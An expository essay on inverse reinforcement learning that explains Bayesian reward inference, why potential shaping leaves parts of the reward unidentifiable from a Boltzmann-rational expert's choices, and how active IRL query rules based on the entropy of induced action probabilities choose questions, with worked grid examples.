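# Measuring reward uncertainty by its effect on policies in inverse reinforcement learning

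## Background: inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, a learner observes an expert acting in an environment whose workings the learner knows, and looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's choices. The uses of IRL listed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) include studying animal behaviour and tackling engineering tasks for which a good reward is hard to write by hand.

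Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell first treated it formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty they called degeneracy and the one that concerns us here. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert's behaviour.

### A decision problem on six cells

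The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states.

| start | mud | goal |
|---|---|---|
| dry 1 | dry 2 | dry 3 |

The agent begins at the start and moves one cell at a time to an adjacent cell, up, down, left or right. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Entering the mud gives a negative reward $m$, and every other move gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, so a reward received one step later counts for nine tenths as much.

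A policy $\pi$ specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards from state $s$ onwards. Going straight through the mud has value $m + 0.9 \times 10 = m + 9$ from the start. The dry detour takes four moves and has value $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$.

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. Under the best possible policy the Q-values, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman equation

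$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

and only one function satisfies it. At the start, $Q^*(\text{right}) = m + 9$ and $Q^*(\text{down}) = 7.29$. Wading is therefore optimal when $m > -1.71$ and the detour is optimal when $m < -1.71$. In the other cells the best move is the same for every negative $m$.

### Bayesian IRL

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger grid of the same kind as an illustration, where the unknowns are the rewards of mud, water and lava. In our smaller grid, suppose the learner knows everything except $m$. How should it update its belief about $m$ after seeing the expert move?

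Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered with Bayes' theorem. The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions. It also needs a likelihood, the probability of the expert's choices under each candidate reward. The usual choice is the Boltzmann likelihood:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*_R(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta Q^*_R(s,b))}.$$

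An expert who follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational. Good actions are more probable than bad ones, but mistakes happen, and cheap mistakes happen more often than costly ones. At $\beta = 0$ the expert acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the behaviour approaches the optimal policy. If the expert's policy does not change over time, the probabilities of separate choices multiply, and the reward posterior given a set of demonstrations $D$ is

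$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} P(a \mid s, R).$$

In this example, $\beta = 1$ and the learner considers only two values, $m = -1$ and $m = -3$, which are equally probable beforehand. At the start, the Q-value of moving down is 7.29 under both. The Q-value of the other move is 8 under $m = -1$ and 6 under $m = -3$, so the expert moves down with probability 0.33 in the first case and 0.78 in the second. Observing one move down raises the probability of $m = -3$ from 0.50 to 0.70, and a second raises it to 0.85.

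(Ramachandran and Amir folded the denominator of the likelihood into a constant. It is not constant, because it contains $Q^*_R$ and so varies with the reward. Later authors write it out, and the algebra below relies on it: without the denominator, adding 1 to every reward would make any demonstration more probable.)

Domain knowledge enters through the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior when nothing is known about the rewards beforehand, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states should have negligible reward, and a Beta prior for planning problems in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. When many rewards are unknown, the learner cannot compute the posterior exactly, so it draws samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of rewards that in the long run visits each region in proportion to its posterior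 probability. Each step needs only the ratio of two posterior densities, so the learner does not have to compute the normalising constant.

Each step still takes a lot of computation, because the likelihood of a reward contains $Q^*_R$, and finding $Q^*_R$ requires solving the whole decision problem for that reward. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces this computation by reusing the last solution. It proposes a neighbouring reward vector on a fine grid and checks whether the current optimal policy is still optimal there. If it is not, a few rounds of policy iteration (alternately evaluating a policy and improving it) are usually enough to find the new optimal policy. The sampler then accepts or rejects the proposal according to the ratio of the posteriors.

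They tested the method on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states with two kinds of imperfect simulated expert, one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates came closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an MCMC method whose steps are much simpler to compute. It scales better than PolicyWalk and makes gradients easy to obtain.

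### Three changes to the reward

Dividing the Boltzmann probabilities of two actions in the same state gives

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid s,R)}{P(b \mid s,R)} = \beta\left[Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,b)\right].$$

The expert's choices therefore reveal only the differences between Q-values within a state. A learner cannot detect a change to the reward that shifts all the Q-values of a state by the same amount, however many choices it observes.

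Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the simplest such change. Try $Q^* + c/(1-\gamma)$ as the new solution of the Bellman equation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R + c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') + \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}\right] = Q^*(s,a) + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward shifts every Q-value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, because the shifted values satisfy the Bellman equation and its solution is unique. Since all the Q-values shift by the same amount, the choice probabilities do not change.

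Potential shaping is more general. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and set $R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. For rewards that depend only on state and action, the added term is $\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$. Now try $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a') - \gamma\Phi(s')\right] = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

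The two terms in $\Phi(s')$ cancel, leaving a shift of $-\Phi(s)$ that is the same for every action in $s$. This shift drops out of the Boltzmann formula because the numerator and denominator share the factor $\exp(-\beta\Phi(s))$. In the grid, let $\Phi$ be 1 in the cell dry 1 and 0 elsewhere. The agent receives a bonus of 0.9 for entering that cell and a penalty of 1 for leaving it. Discounted to the moment of entry, the penalty is exactly 0.9, so it cancels the bonus and the detour is still worth 7.29.

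Adding a constant $c$ to the reward is potential shaping with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a terminal state as one that repeats forever with zero reward, and requires $\Phi = 0$ there. A constant potential violates this requirement. If the learner adds 1 to every move in the grid but leaves the reward after arrival at zero, longer routes collect more of the bonus. With $m = -1$, the return from wading rises from 8 to 9.9 and the return from the detour rises from 7.29 to 10.73, so the detour becomes optimal. In tasks that end, adding a constant is therefore harmless only if it is also added at every step after the end.

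Positive scaling behaves differently. Multiplying every reward by $k > 0$ also multiplies every Q-value by $k$, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes the log-odds above $k$ times as large. With $m = -1$ and $\beta = 1$, the expert wades with probability 0.67, and doubling all the rewards raises this to 0.81. A learner can therefore tell the two reward functions apart by counting the expert's mistakes, but only if it knows $\beta$, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

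Ng and colleagues showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that positive scaling and potential shaping preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change to the reward may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the MDP. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed, which is impossible if rewards depend only on state and action. As the algebra suggests, scaling the reward generally changes the choice probabilities.

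Misjudging $\beta$ is a fairly benign error. If the expert's true coefficient is twice the one the learner assumes, then with unlimited data the learner infers a reward twice as large as the true one, up to shaping. Skalse and Abate proved that such a learner still ranks all policies correctly, and that this is the only kind of misspecification to which the Boltzmann model is robust in this sense. However, any loss measured in units of reward is wrong by the same factor.

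The scale of the rewards also causes problems for sampling. Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk converges quickly when the rewards are small, of order $1/N$ for $N$ states, and argued that this was hardly a restriction because rescaling the rewards afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that rescaling does change the likelihood, and therefore the posterior. If the rewards cannot be rescaled, the bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the scale by convention, writing the reward as a weighted sum of state features and requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1.

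### Active IRL

So far the learner has taken whatever demonstrations came its way. Expert time is scarce, and the situations where mistakes are most costly may be rare in ordinary demonstrations. In active IRL the learner chooses what to ask, and Lopes and colleagues were the first to propose this. The procedure is a loop:

1. Sample reward functions from the current posterior.
2. Score every possible question with a query rule (acquisition function).
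3. Put the highest-scoring question to the expert.
4. Add the answer to the demonstrations and update the posterior.
5. Check whether to stop, and if not, return to the first step.

In Lopes and colleagues' version, the learner asks about a state and the expert supplies the action. Bajgar and colleagues let the learner choose a starting state, from which the expert demonstrates a whole trajectory. This is more natural in a task like driving, where an expert would find it easier to drive for a while in a simulator than to label unrelated snapshots. In both versions, the amount of computation grows quickly. A learner that draws 1,000 rewards before each of 20 questions must solve about 20,000 decision problems, even if most of them resemble the one before.

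The query rule has had far more attention than the stopping check. The loop that Lopes and colleagues published has no stopping check, and Bajgar and colleagues run theirs until it has used a fixed number of demonstrations. Brown and Niekum suggested an alternative, using the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. The robot could keep requesting demonstrations until it had high confidence that its value loss, the return it gives up relative to the optimal policy, was within an acceptable margin.

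### Knowing the reward and acting well

The choice of query rule depends on the learner's aim, and Ramachandran and Amir distinguished two. In reward learning, the aim is to learn the reward itself, as when a biologist wants to know what motivates a mouse in a maze. Bajgar and colleagues formalise this as minimising the entropy of the reward posterior, a measure of how spread out it is. In apprenticeship learning, the learner infers the reward in order to find an apprentice policy that performs well under the expert's true reward.

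For the second aim, the learner does not need to identify a single true reward. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its expected value over the posterior equals its value under the posterior mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore also minimises expected value loss, as Ramachandran and Amir showed. They state this for every $p$-norm of the losses across states, but the linearity argument covers only sums and weighted averages of losses, which is the case that matters here. In the two-hypothesis example, the prior mean is $m = -2$ and wading is worth 7 on average, so an apprentice that has not yet observed the expert should take the detour.

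An apprentice can even outperform the expert it learns from, because a Boltzmann-rational expert sometimes takes actions that are suboptimal under its own reward. Maximising average return is a reasonable goal for the apprentice, but in safety-critical settings Bajgar and colleagues instead require a policy whose return is, with high posterior probability, within a chosen margin of the optimum.

The two aims often call for the same questions, but they can differ when the remaining uncertainty about the reward doesn't affect the best route. Suppose the posterior for $m$ is spread evenly between $-20$ and $-2$. The reward is still very uncertain, but every value in that range is below $-1.71$, so the best route avoids the mud. Now suppose the posterior lies entirely between $-1.8$ and $-1.6$. The reward is almost known and the best route is still in doubt, although choosing the wrong one would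 reduce the return by at most 0.11.

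## Why uncertainty about reward parameters does not vanish

A learner who is unsure whether the penalty for mud is 2 or 20 can narrow the range by watching the expert for longer, but longer watching does not help with other parts of the reward. Potential shaping changes the rewards without changing any choice probability, so demonstrations cannot distinguish one shaped version from another. However many demonstrations the learner sees, the reward posterior stays spread out along the directions of shaping, and the prior determines how widely.

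### The factorisation

Rewrite the reward parameters as a pair $(\varphi, \psi)$, where $\varphi$ determines the probability of every possible answer from the expert and $\psi$ has no effect on any of them. (The lower-case $\varphi$ has nothing to do with the potential $\Phi$.) Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, calls this a transparent parameterisation. The likelihood $p(D \mid \varphi, \psi)$ is then just $p(D \mid \varphi)$, and Bayes' theorem gives

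$$p(\varphi,\psi \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \varphi)\,p(\varphi)}{p(D)}\; p(\psi \mid \varphi) = p(\varphi \mid D)\,p(\psi \mid \varphi).$$

The data appear only in the first factor, so the distribution of $\psi$ given $\varphi$ is the same as in the learner's prior, no matter what the expert did or how often.

The law of total variance turns this into a limit:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\psi \mid D) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\psi \mid \varphi) \mid D\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[\psi \mid \varphi] \mid D\right).$$

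As demonstrations accumulate, the posterior for $\varphi$ concentrates around the true value $\varphi_0$. The second term then goes to zero, provided the conditional mean varies smoothly with $\varphi$. The first term goes to $\mathrm{Var}(\psi \mid \varphi_0)$, which can be computed from the prior before any demonstrations.

This kind of uncertainty also occurs outside reward learning. In Gustafson's example, 787 people were surveyed, of whom 699 tested negative for HIV, 52 tested positive and 36 had missing results. If people with missing results may differ from the rest, the data contain no information about the share of them who are infected, so a uniform prior on that share stays uniform. Even if the survey grew without limit and the proportions held, the prevalence could still be anything from 6.6% to 11.2%.

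Bayesian statisticians have long known this and mostly have not seen it as a problem. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, trace the discussion back to Dennis Lindley, who remarked in 1971 that a lack of identification causes Bayesians no real difficulty, because a proper prior always yields a proper posterior. That is true, but part of such a posterior is prior opinion that no data can test. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) describes how to leave that opinion out by putting the prior on the choice probabilities alone and reporting the whole set of parameter values consistent with each draw. If the model is correct, the posterior concentrates on the true set, which may still be large.

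### Two actions

Take one state with two actions, either of which ends the task, so that each Q-value is simply the reward of that action. The learner's prior makes $r_1$ and $r_2$ independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\beta = 1$. The expert chooses action 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, so $\varphi = r_1 - r_2$ and we can take $\psi = r_1 + r_2$. Both have variance 2. Their covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(r_1) - \mathrm{Var}(r_2) = 0$, and since they are jointly normal this makes them independent. The posterior for $r_1 + r_2$ is therefore normal with variance 2 after any number of observations. Because $r_1 = (\varphi + \psi)/2$,

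$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 \mid D) = \tfrac14\left[\mathrm{Var}(\varphi \mid D) + 2\right] \;\to\; 0.5.$$

The expert in the table has a true difference of 1 and so picks action 1 with probability 0.73. The middle rows use a normal approximation, in which the variance of $\varphi$ after $n$ observed choices is about $1/(0.5 + 0.197n)$.

| Choices observed | Variance of $r_1 - r_2$ | Variance of $r_1 + r_2$ | Variance of $r_1$ | Standard deviation of P(action 1) | Entropy of $(r_1, r_2)$, in nats |
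|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.26 | 2.84 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.501 | 0.014 | −0.15 |
| no limit | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | $-\infty$ |

After 1,000 choices, the learner can predict the expert almost perfectly but still has a standard deviation of 0.71 on each reward. The errors in the two reward estimates are almost perfectly correlated. If the estimate of $r_1$ is too high, the estimate of $r_2$ is too high by nearly the same amount, so the errors nearly cancel when the two rewards are compared.

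The limit of 0.5 depends on the prior. Suppose the variance of $r_2$ were 4 instead of 1. The sum and the difference would then be correlated, and learning that action 1 is much better would suggest that $r_2$ is low, since $r_2$ varies more. Unlimited data would reduce the variance of the sum from 5 to 3.2, but no further. Florens and Simoni make the general point that when the prior links the two parts, data about the identified part also shift beliefs about the other. The data never change the distribution of $\psi$ *given* $\varphi$.

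Bounds on the rewards can make this indirect learning very informative. If both rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the learner infers from the expert's choices that the difference is 0.9, then $r_2$ must lie between 0 and 0.1, and the learner knows both rewards to within 0.1. If the difference is 0, $r_2$ could still be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the learner has learned nothing about its level.

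A perfectly optimal expert would reveal less than this fallible one, whose mistakes show how much better action 1 is. The optimal expert would always choose action 1, so the learner would find out only that $r_1 > r_2$. With the original prior, the variance of each reward would fall to 0.68 after one observation and stay there.

### Counting the unidentified directions

In a larger problem with a Boltzmann-rational expert, the number of unidentified directions has a simple formula. Take any choice probabilities $\pi$, all of them positive, and any function $V$ of the state whatsoever. Define

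$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \max_b \log \pi(b \mid s)\right], \qquad R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

The largest Q-value in each state is $V(s)$, so $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward $R$. Putting $Q$ into the Boltzmann formula gives back $\pi$. Every choice of $V$ therefore yields exactly one reward that explains the behaviour perfectly, and the behaviour cannot show which $V$ is right. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved the corresponding theorem for a slightly different expert, one that maximises return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

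With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to learn. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so a state supplies 3 independent numbers and the whole policy supplies 30. The remaining 10 dimensions are the 10 values of $V$, and they match the 10 values of a shaping potential. If the prior makes all 40 rewards independent with variance 1, their total variance falls from 40 to 10 and stays there. (Rotate the axes so that ten of them span the shaping directions. Independent standard normal variables remain so after a rotation, and the data shrink only the other thirty.)

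The problem is much worse when the reward also depends on the next state. There are then 400 parameters, but the expert's policy still supplies only 30 numbers. The total variance can fall from 400 to 370 at best. If a learner's progress were measured by the average variance per parameter, that measure would fall only from 1 to 0.925, even once the learner knew everything about the expert's choices.

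All of this assumes that the learner observes the expert in every state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to general state and action spaces and finds a second source of ambiguity besides potential shaping: rewards can change freely wherever the expert goes with probability zero. A learner that can query the expert about any state avoids this second ambiguity, which is one practical argument for active IRL.

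### When the variance does shrink

In IRL, uncertainty about reward parameters persists only along unidentified directions. Many applications use far fewer reward parameters than there are states and actions, and may have no such directions. In the six-cell grid, for example, only $m$ is unknown. With $\beta = 1$, the log-odds that the expert moves down at the start are $7.29 - (m + 9) = -1.71 - m$. A learner can estimate these log-odds from the expert's moves and solve for $m$, so the posterior variance goes to zero as it observes more moves.

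Whether the learner can recover the reward parameters exactly depends on whether any combination of them amounts to a shaping. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that, when experts must also respect a safety constraint, the learner can recover the reward exactly if the family of candidate rewards meets the space spanned by the shaping transformations and the safety cost only at the origin. Without a constraint, only the shaping transformations matter. In the problem with 10 states and 4 actions, the learner cannot recover the parameters of a linear family with more than 30 of them, because the family and the 10 shaping directions cannot fit into 40 dimensions without overlapping. It may be able to recover those of a smaller family. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*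 (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a matrix rank condition that determines whether the learner can recover a reward built from chosen features by observing two experts who share that reward but act in different environments.

A reward with few parameters can still be unidentifiable, however. Suppose the reward depends only on the current cell of a 10-cell grid, giving 10 parameters, and the task never ends and each move takes the agent to a neighbouring cell. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, all routes from a given cell are on white at the same times, so adding 1 to the reward of every white cell raises the value of these routes equally and changes no choice. The same is true of the black cells. Two directions in parameter space therefore remain unidentified, although 10 is well below 30. If the agent may also stay where it is, routes can differ in how long they spend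 on white, and the only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every cell's reward. Fixing one cell's reward in advance removes that ambiguity too.

Such restrictions reduce uncertainty by adding an assumption that may be impossible to check against the data. In the HIV survey, Gustafson considered a prior that gives half its weight to the hypothesis that results go missing at random, which would identify the prevalence. In the limit of unlimited data, this prior reduced the typical error by 16% when averaged over cases where the hypothesis held half the time. It raised the error by 12% where the hypothesis never held. A designer who declares that the reward depends on three terrain types makes a similar assumption, but gives it all the prior weight. I don't think that is unreasonable, but the resulting small posterior variance comes partly from the assumption.

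### Variance and entropy

The last column of the two-action table gives the differential entropy, which behaves differently from the variances. Differential entropy is the usual extension of entropy to continuous quantities, and it measures the volume a distribution occupies. For a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it equals $\frac12 \log\left[(2\pi e)^d \det \Sigma\right]$. In the two-action case $\det \Sigma = \frac12 \mathrm{Var}(\varphi \mid D)$, which goes to zero because the posterior narrows to a ridge of fixed length and vanishing width. The entropy therefore falls without limit, even though the standard deviation of each reward never drops below about 0.71.

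In general the entropy splits in the same way as the posterior:

$$h(\varphi,\psi \mid D) = h(\varphi \mid D) + \mathbb{E}\left[h(\psi \mid \varphi) \mid D\right].$$

If the two parts are independent in the prior, the second term, which comes from the unidentified part, is constant. It cancels when entropy is compared between steps, so any fall in entropy comes from learning about $\varphi$. Entropy is therefore the better measure of progress. Total variance is the better warning for someone who wants the rewards themselves, because it has a positive lower bound whenever an unidentified direction remains uncertain.

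Neither total variance nor entropy makes a good stopping rule. In the two-action case, a learner that waits for the total variance to fall below 0.9 will ask questions forever, because the limit is 1. An entropy threshold will eventually be reached, but its meaning depends on the units of reward. If we measure rewards in units one tenth as large, every reward value becomes ten times larger and the entropy after 1,000 choices rises from −0.15 to 4.46, with no change in what the learner knows. Lopes and colleagues warned that differential entropy lacks the attractive properties of ordinary entropy, and their own query rule first divides the continuous range into intervals.

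Dividing the rewards into intervals restores a lower limit on the entropy. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ each be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The nine possible pairs have an entropy of 3.17 bits. If the learner finds that the difference is 2, only one pair fits and the entropy is zero, while a difference of 0 leaves three pairs and 1.58 bits. On average over the prior, 0.97 bits remain however long the learner watches.

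### Why information gain ignores the unidentified part

One might expect a query rule based on uncertainty about the reward to waste its questions on $\psi$, where so much uncertainty sits. This is true of some rules and false of expected information gain. Let $A$ be the expert's answer to a proposed question. The expected information gain about the whole reward is the mutual information between the answer and the reward, and the chain rule splits it:

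$$I(A;\varphi,\psi \mid D) = I(A;\varphi \mid D) + I(A;\psi \mid \varphi, D) = I(A;\varphi \mid D).$$

The second term is zero because the answer is independent of $\psi$ once $\varphi$ is known. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) computes the score by averaging $\log p(A \mid R) - \log p(A \mid D)$ over sampled rewards and answers. Two sampled rewards that differ by a shaping give every answer the same probability, so they contribute identically, and the learner never needs to work out which directions are unidentified. In the two-action case, the first question scores 0.22 bits. After 1,000 choices, the next question scores less than 0.001 bits, which correctly indicates that there is nothing left to find out, even though the variance of each reward remains at 0.5.

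Rules that score the spread of the values themselves lack this protection. Bajgar and colleagues tested a rule that selects the state to ask about by finding the one whose Q-values have the highest entropy. In a 6×6 grid with three unknown terrain rewards, the rule did better than random questions at first but later did worse, because it kept selecting states where no answer could reduce the uncertainty. In a 7×7 grid with an independent random reward in every state, it did no better than random questions even at the start.

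Information gain about the reward has a different weakness. For example, a task with $\beta = 1$ has two states with two actions each and ends after one choice. In the first state, the learner knows that action 1 is better, by either 0.5 or 3 with equal probability. In the second state, one action is better by 0.5, but the learner does not know which.

- In the first state the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.62 or 0.95. These are easy to tell apart, and a question is worth 0.13 bits.
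- In the second state the probability is 0.62 or 0.38, and a question is worth 0.04 bits.

The rule selects a question about the first state, where the expected information gain is three times as large but no answer can change what the apprentice does. A question about the second state would lower the expected loss there from 0.25 to 0.19. The size of the gap in the first state can be learned, and it might interest a biologist studying the expert's motives, but it doesn't help the apprentice. Bajgar and colleagues draw the same contrast between this rule, which they call Reward-EIG, and rules that target the policy.

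### Which differences matter to a decision

Value loss also does not depend on the unidentified part of the reward, which makes it a possible replacement for reward uncertainty. Potential shaping lowers the value of every policy from state $s$ by the same $\Phi(s)$, since the later terms cancel along any trajectory, so the difference $V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$ between the optimal and apprentice policies does not change. With a known $\beta$ and an unchanged environment, the value loss is therefore a function of $\varphi$ alone, and enough data can reduce the uncertainty about it to zero.

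Whether leftover ambiguity does harm depends on what the learner will use the reward for. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure this harm by assigning each use a loss function and finding the smallest worst-case loss the learner can achieve across all rewards consistent with the data. Suppose both rewards in the two-action case lie between 0 and 1, and the learner knows that action 1's reward is higher by 0.2. For planning in the same environment, the worst-case loss is 0 because action 1 is best under every remaining candidate. For reporting the reward itself, with straight-line distance as the loss, the best guess is the middle of the remaining segment, which could be off by 0.57. Skalse and Abate instead ask whether all the remaining rewards are equivalent for the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli object that a yes-or-no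 answer does not distinguish a trivial difference from a ruinous one, and I think they are right when the learner can ask only a limited number of questions.

For an apprentice acting in the expert's environment, differences between candidate rewards fall into three groups. The six-cell grid with $\beta = 1$ has an example of each.

| Difference between two candidate rewards | Can the expert's choices reveal it? | Best route from the start | Loss from acting on the wrong one |
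|---|---|---|---|
| **Unidentified:** with or without a bonus of 0.9 for entering dry 1 and a penalty of 1 for leaving it | never | the same | 0 |
| **Identified but irrelevant to the best action:** $m = -20$ or $m = -30$ | yes, in principle | the detour in both cases | 0 |
| **Changes the best action:** $m = -1$ or $m = -3$ | yes | through the mud, or the detour | 0.71 or 1.29 |

A learner relying on choices at the start could in principle distinguish the two values in the middle row, but it would take a very long time. At $m = -20$ the expert wades about once in 88 million visits to the start, and at $m = -30$ far more rarely. Measured by posterior variance, this difference of 10 would be a large uncertainty, much larger than the difference of 2 between $m = -1$ and $m = -3$.

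Differences that change the best action should be weighted by how much value the wrong action loses, because choosing the wrong action loses almost nothing when $m$ is close to $-1.71$. If $m$ is equally likely to be $-1$ or $-3$, the expected loss is 0.36 for the detour and 0.65 for wading.

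## Entropy of the induced actions as a measure of uncertainty

A learner can measure its uncertainty by how much the expert's action probabilities vary between candidate rewards, instead of how much the rewards themselves vary. The unidentified directions then don't contribute, since they leave those probabilities unchanged. Lopes and colleagues built their query rule on this idea. Their simplest example is a state with only one available action. Every reward function implies the same choice there, so a question about that state would be useless even if the learner knows almost nothing about the reward. They also needed a way to rank states to ask about, which the variance of the reward posterior can't provide. The posterior is a distribution over whole reward functions, so its variance is the same in every state.

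### From sampled rewards to a score

The rule has five steps:

1. Draw $N$ reward functions from the posterior.
2. Solve the decision problem for each sampled reward $R_i$ and record the probability $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ of every action in every state.
3. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $K$ bins of equal width. For each state and action, find the fraction $\mu_{sa}(k)$ of the $N$ probabilities that falls into bin $k$.
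4. Compute the entropy of these fractions and average it over the actions:

$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k} \mu_{sa}(k)\,\log \mu_{sa}(k).$$

5. Ask the expert about the state with the highest $\bar H(s)$.

Binning the probabilities avoids the problems of differential entropy described earlier. The score is zero if each action's probability falls in the same bin under every sampled reward.

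In the six-cell grid with $\beta = 1$ and ten bins, suppose the learner has drawn eight values of $m$: $-1.2$, $-1.5$, $-2.5$, $-3$, $-5$, $-8$, $-12$ and $-20$. At the start, a Boltzmann-rational expert moves down with probability 0.38, 0.45, 0.69 and 0.78 under the first four values, and with probability 0.96 or more under the others. The first four probabilities fall in separate bins and the other four share the top bin, so the entropy is $4 \times \frac18 \times 3 + \frac12 \times 1 = 2$ bits. The probabilities of moving right mirror these and have the same entropy, so the start scores 2 bits, more than any other cell. The four values from $-5$ to $-20$ account for most of the variance in $m$ but count as a single possibility. This is appropriate for an apprentice, because the detour is best under all four.

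The cell dry 1 scores 0.81 bits, although moving right is the best action there under all eight rewards. The alternative is to go back to the start, whose value depends on $m$ when wading is worthwhile. The expert therefore moves right with probability 0.75 or 0.79 under the two mildest penalties and 0.82 under the other six. The score is above zero only because a bin edge at 0.80 separates these probabilities. The learner would still ask about the start first.

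Lopes and colleagues do not specify whether $\pi_i$ is the Boltzmann-rational policy for $R_i$ or the optimal one. An optimal policy with no ties gives every action a probability of 0 or 1, so only the bottom and top bins fill, and the score of dry 1 falls to zero. The plots for their first experiment show the optimal action. Bajgar and colleagues read the rule as using the Boltzmann-rational policy, and the calculations below use it too unless otherwise noted.

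### Where choosing the questions helped

In that first experiment an agent moves left or right along 21 states, numbered from $-1$ to $1$ in steps of 0.1. The reward is a quadratic function of position, $\theta_1(x - \theta_2)^2$, and the learner has to find both parameters. The true reward is $-(x - 0.15)^2$, so the expert heads for 0.15 from either side. The learner began with the expert's actions in the three leftmost and three rightmost states, which showed that the reward peaks somewhere between $-0.8$ and $0.8$. It then asked about the states 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order, and its policy was optimal after the fourth answer.

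This is roughly bisection, as Lopes and colleagues point out. The expert's direction could switch in any of the 16 gaps between neighbouring states from $-0.8$ to $0.8$, so any method needs at least four left-or-right answers to identify the gap. The rule has no explicit step for halving an interval, but the sampled rewards disagree most about the states near the middle of the remaining range, so entropy is highest there.

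They also ran the rule on a continuous square in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid a puddle. The learner had to infer the location of each and the size of the reward and the penalty. In the run they show, the learner asked about states around the goal and the puddle. Both examples are illustrations and do not compare the rule with other ways of asking.

Two grid experiments, each averaged over 50 trials, compared a learner that chose its questions with one that asked at random. In a 15×15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, the learner that chose its questions needed about a third as many samples to reach the same policy error. In a 10×10 grid where every cell had its own unknown reward between 0 and 1, choosing the questions had no apparent advantage.

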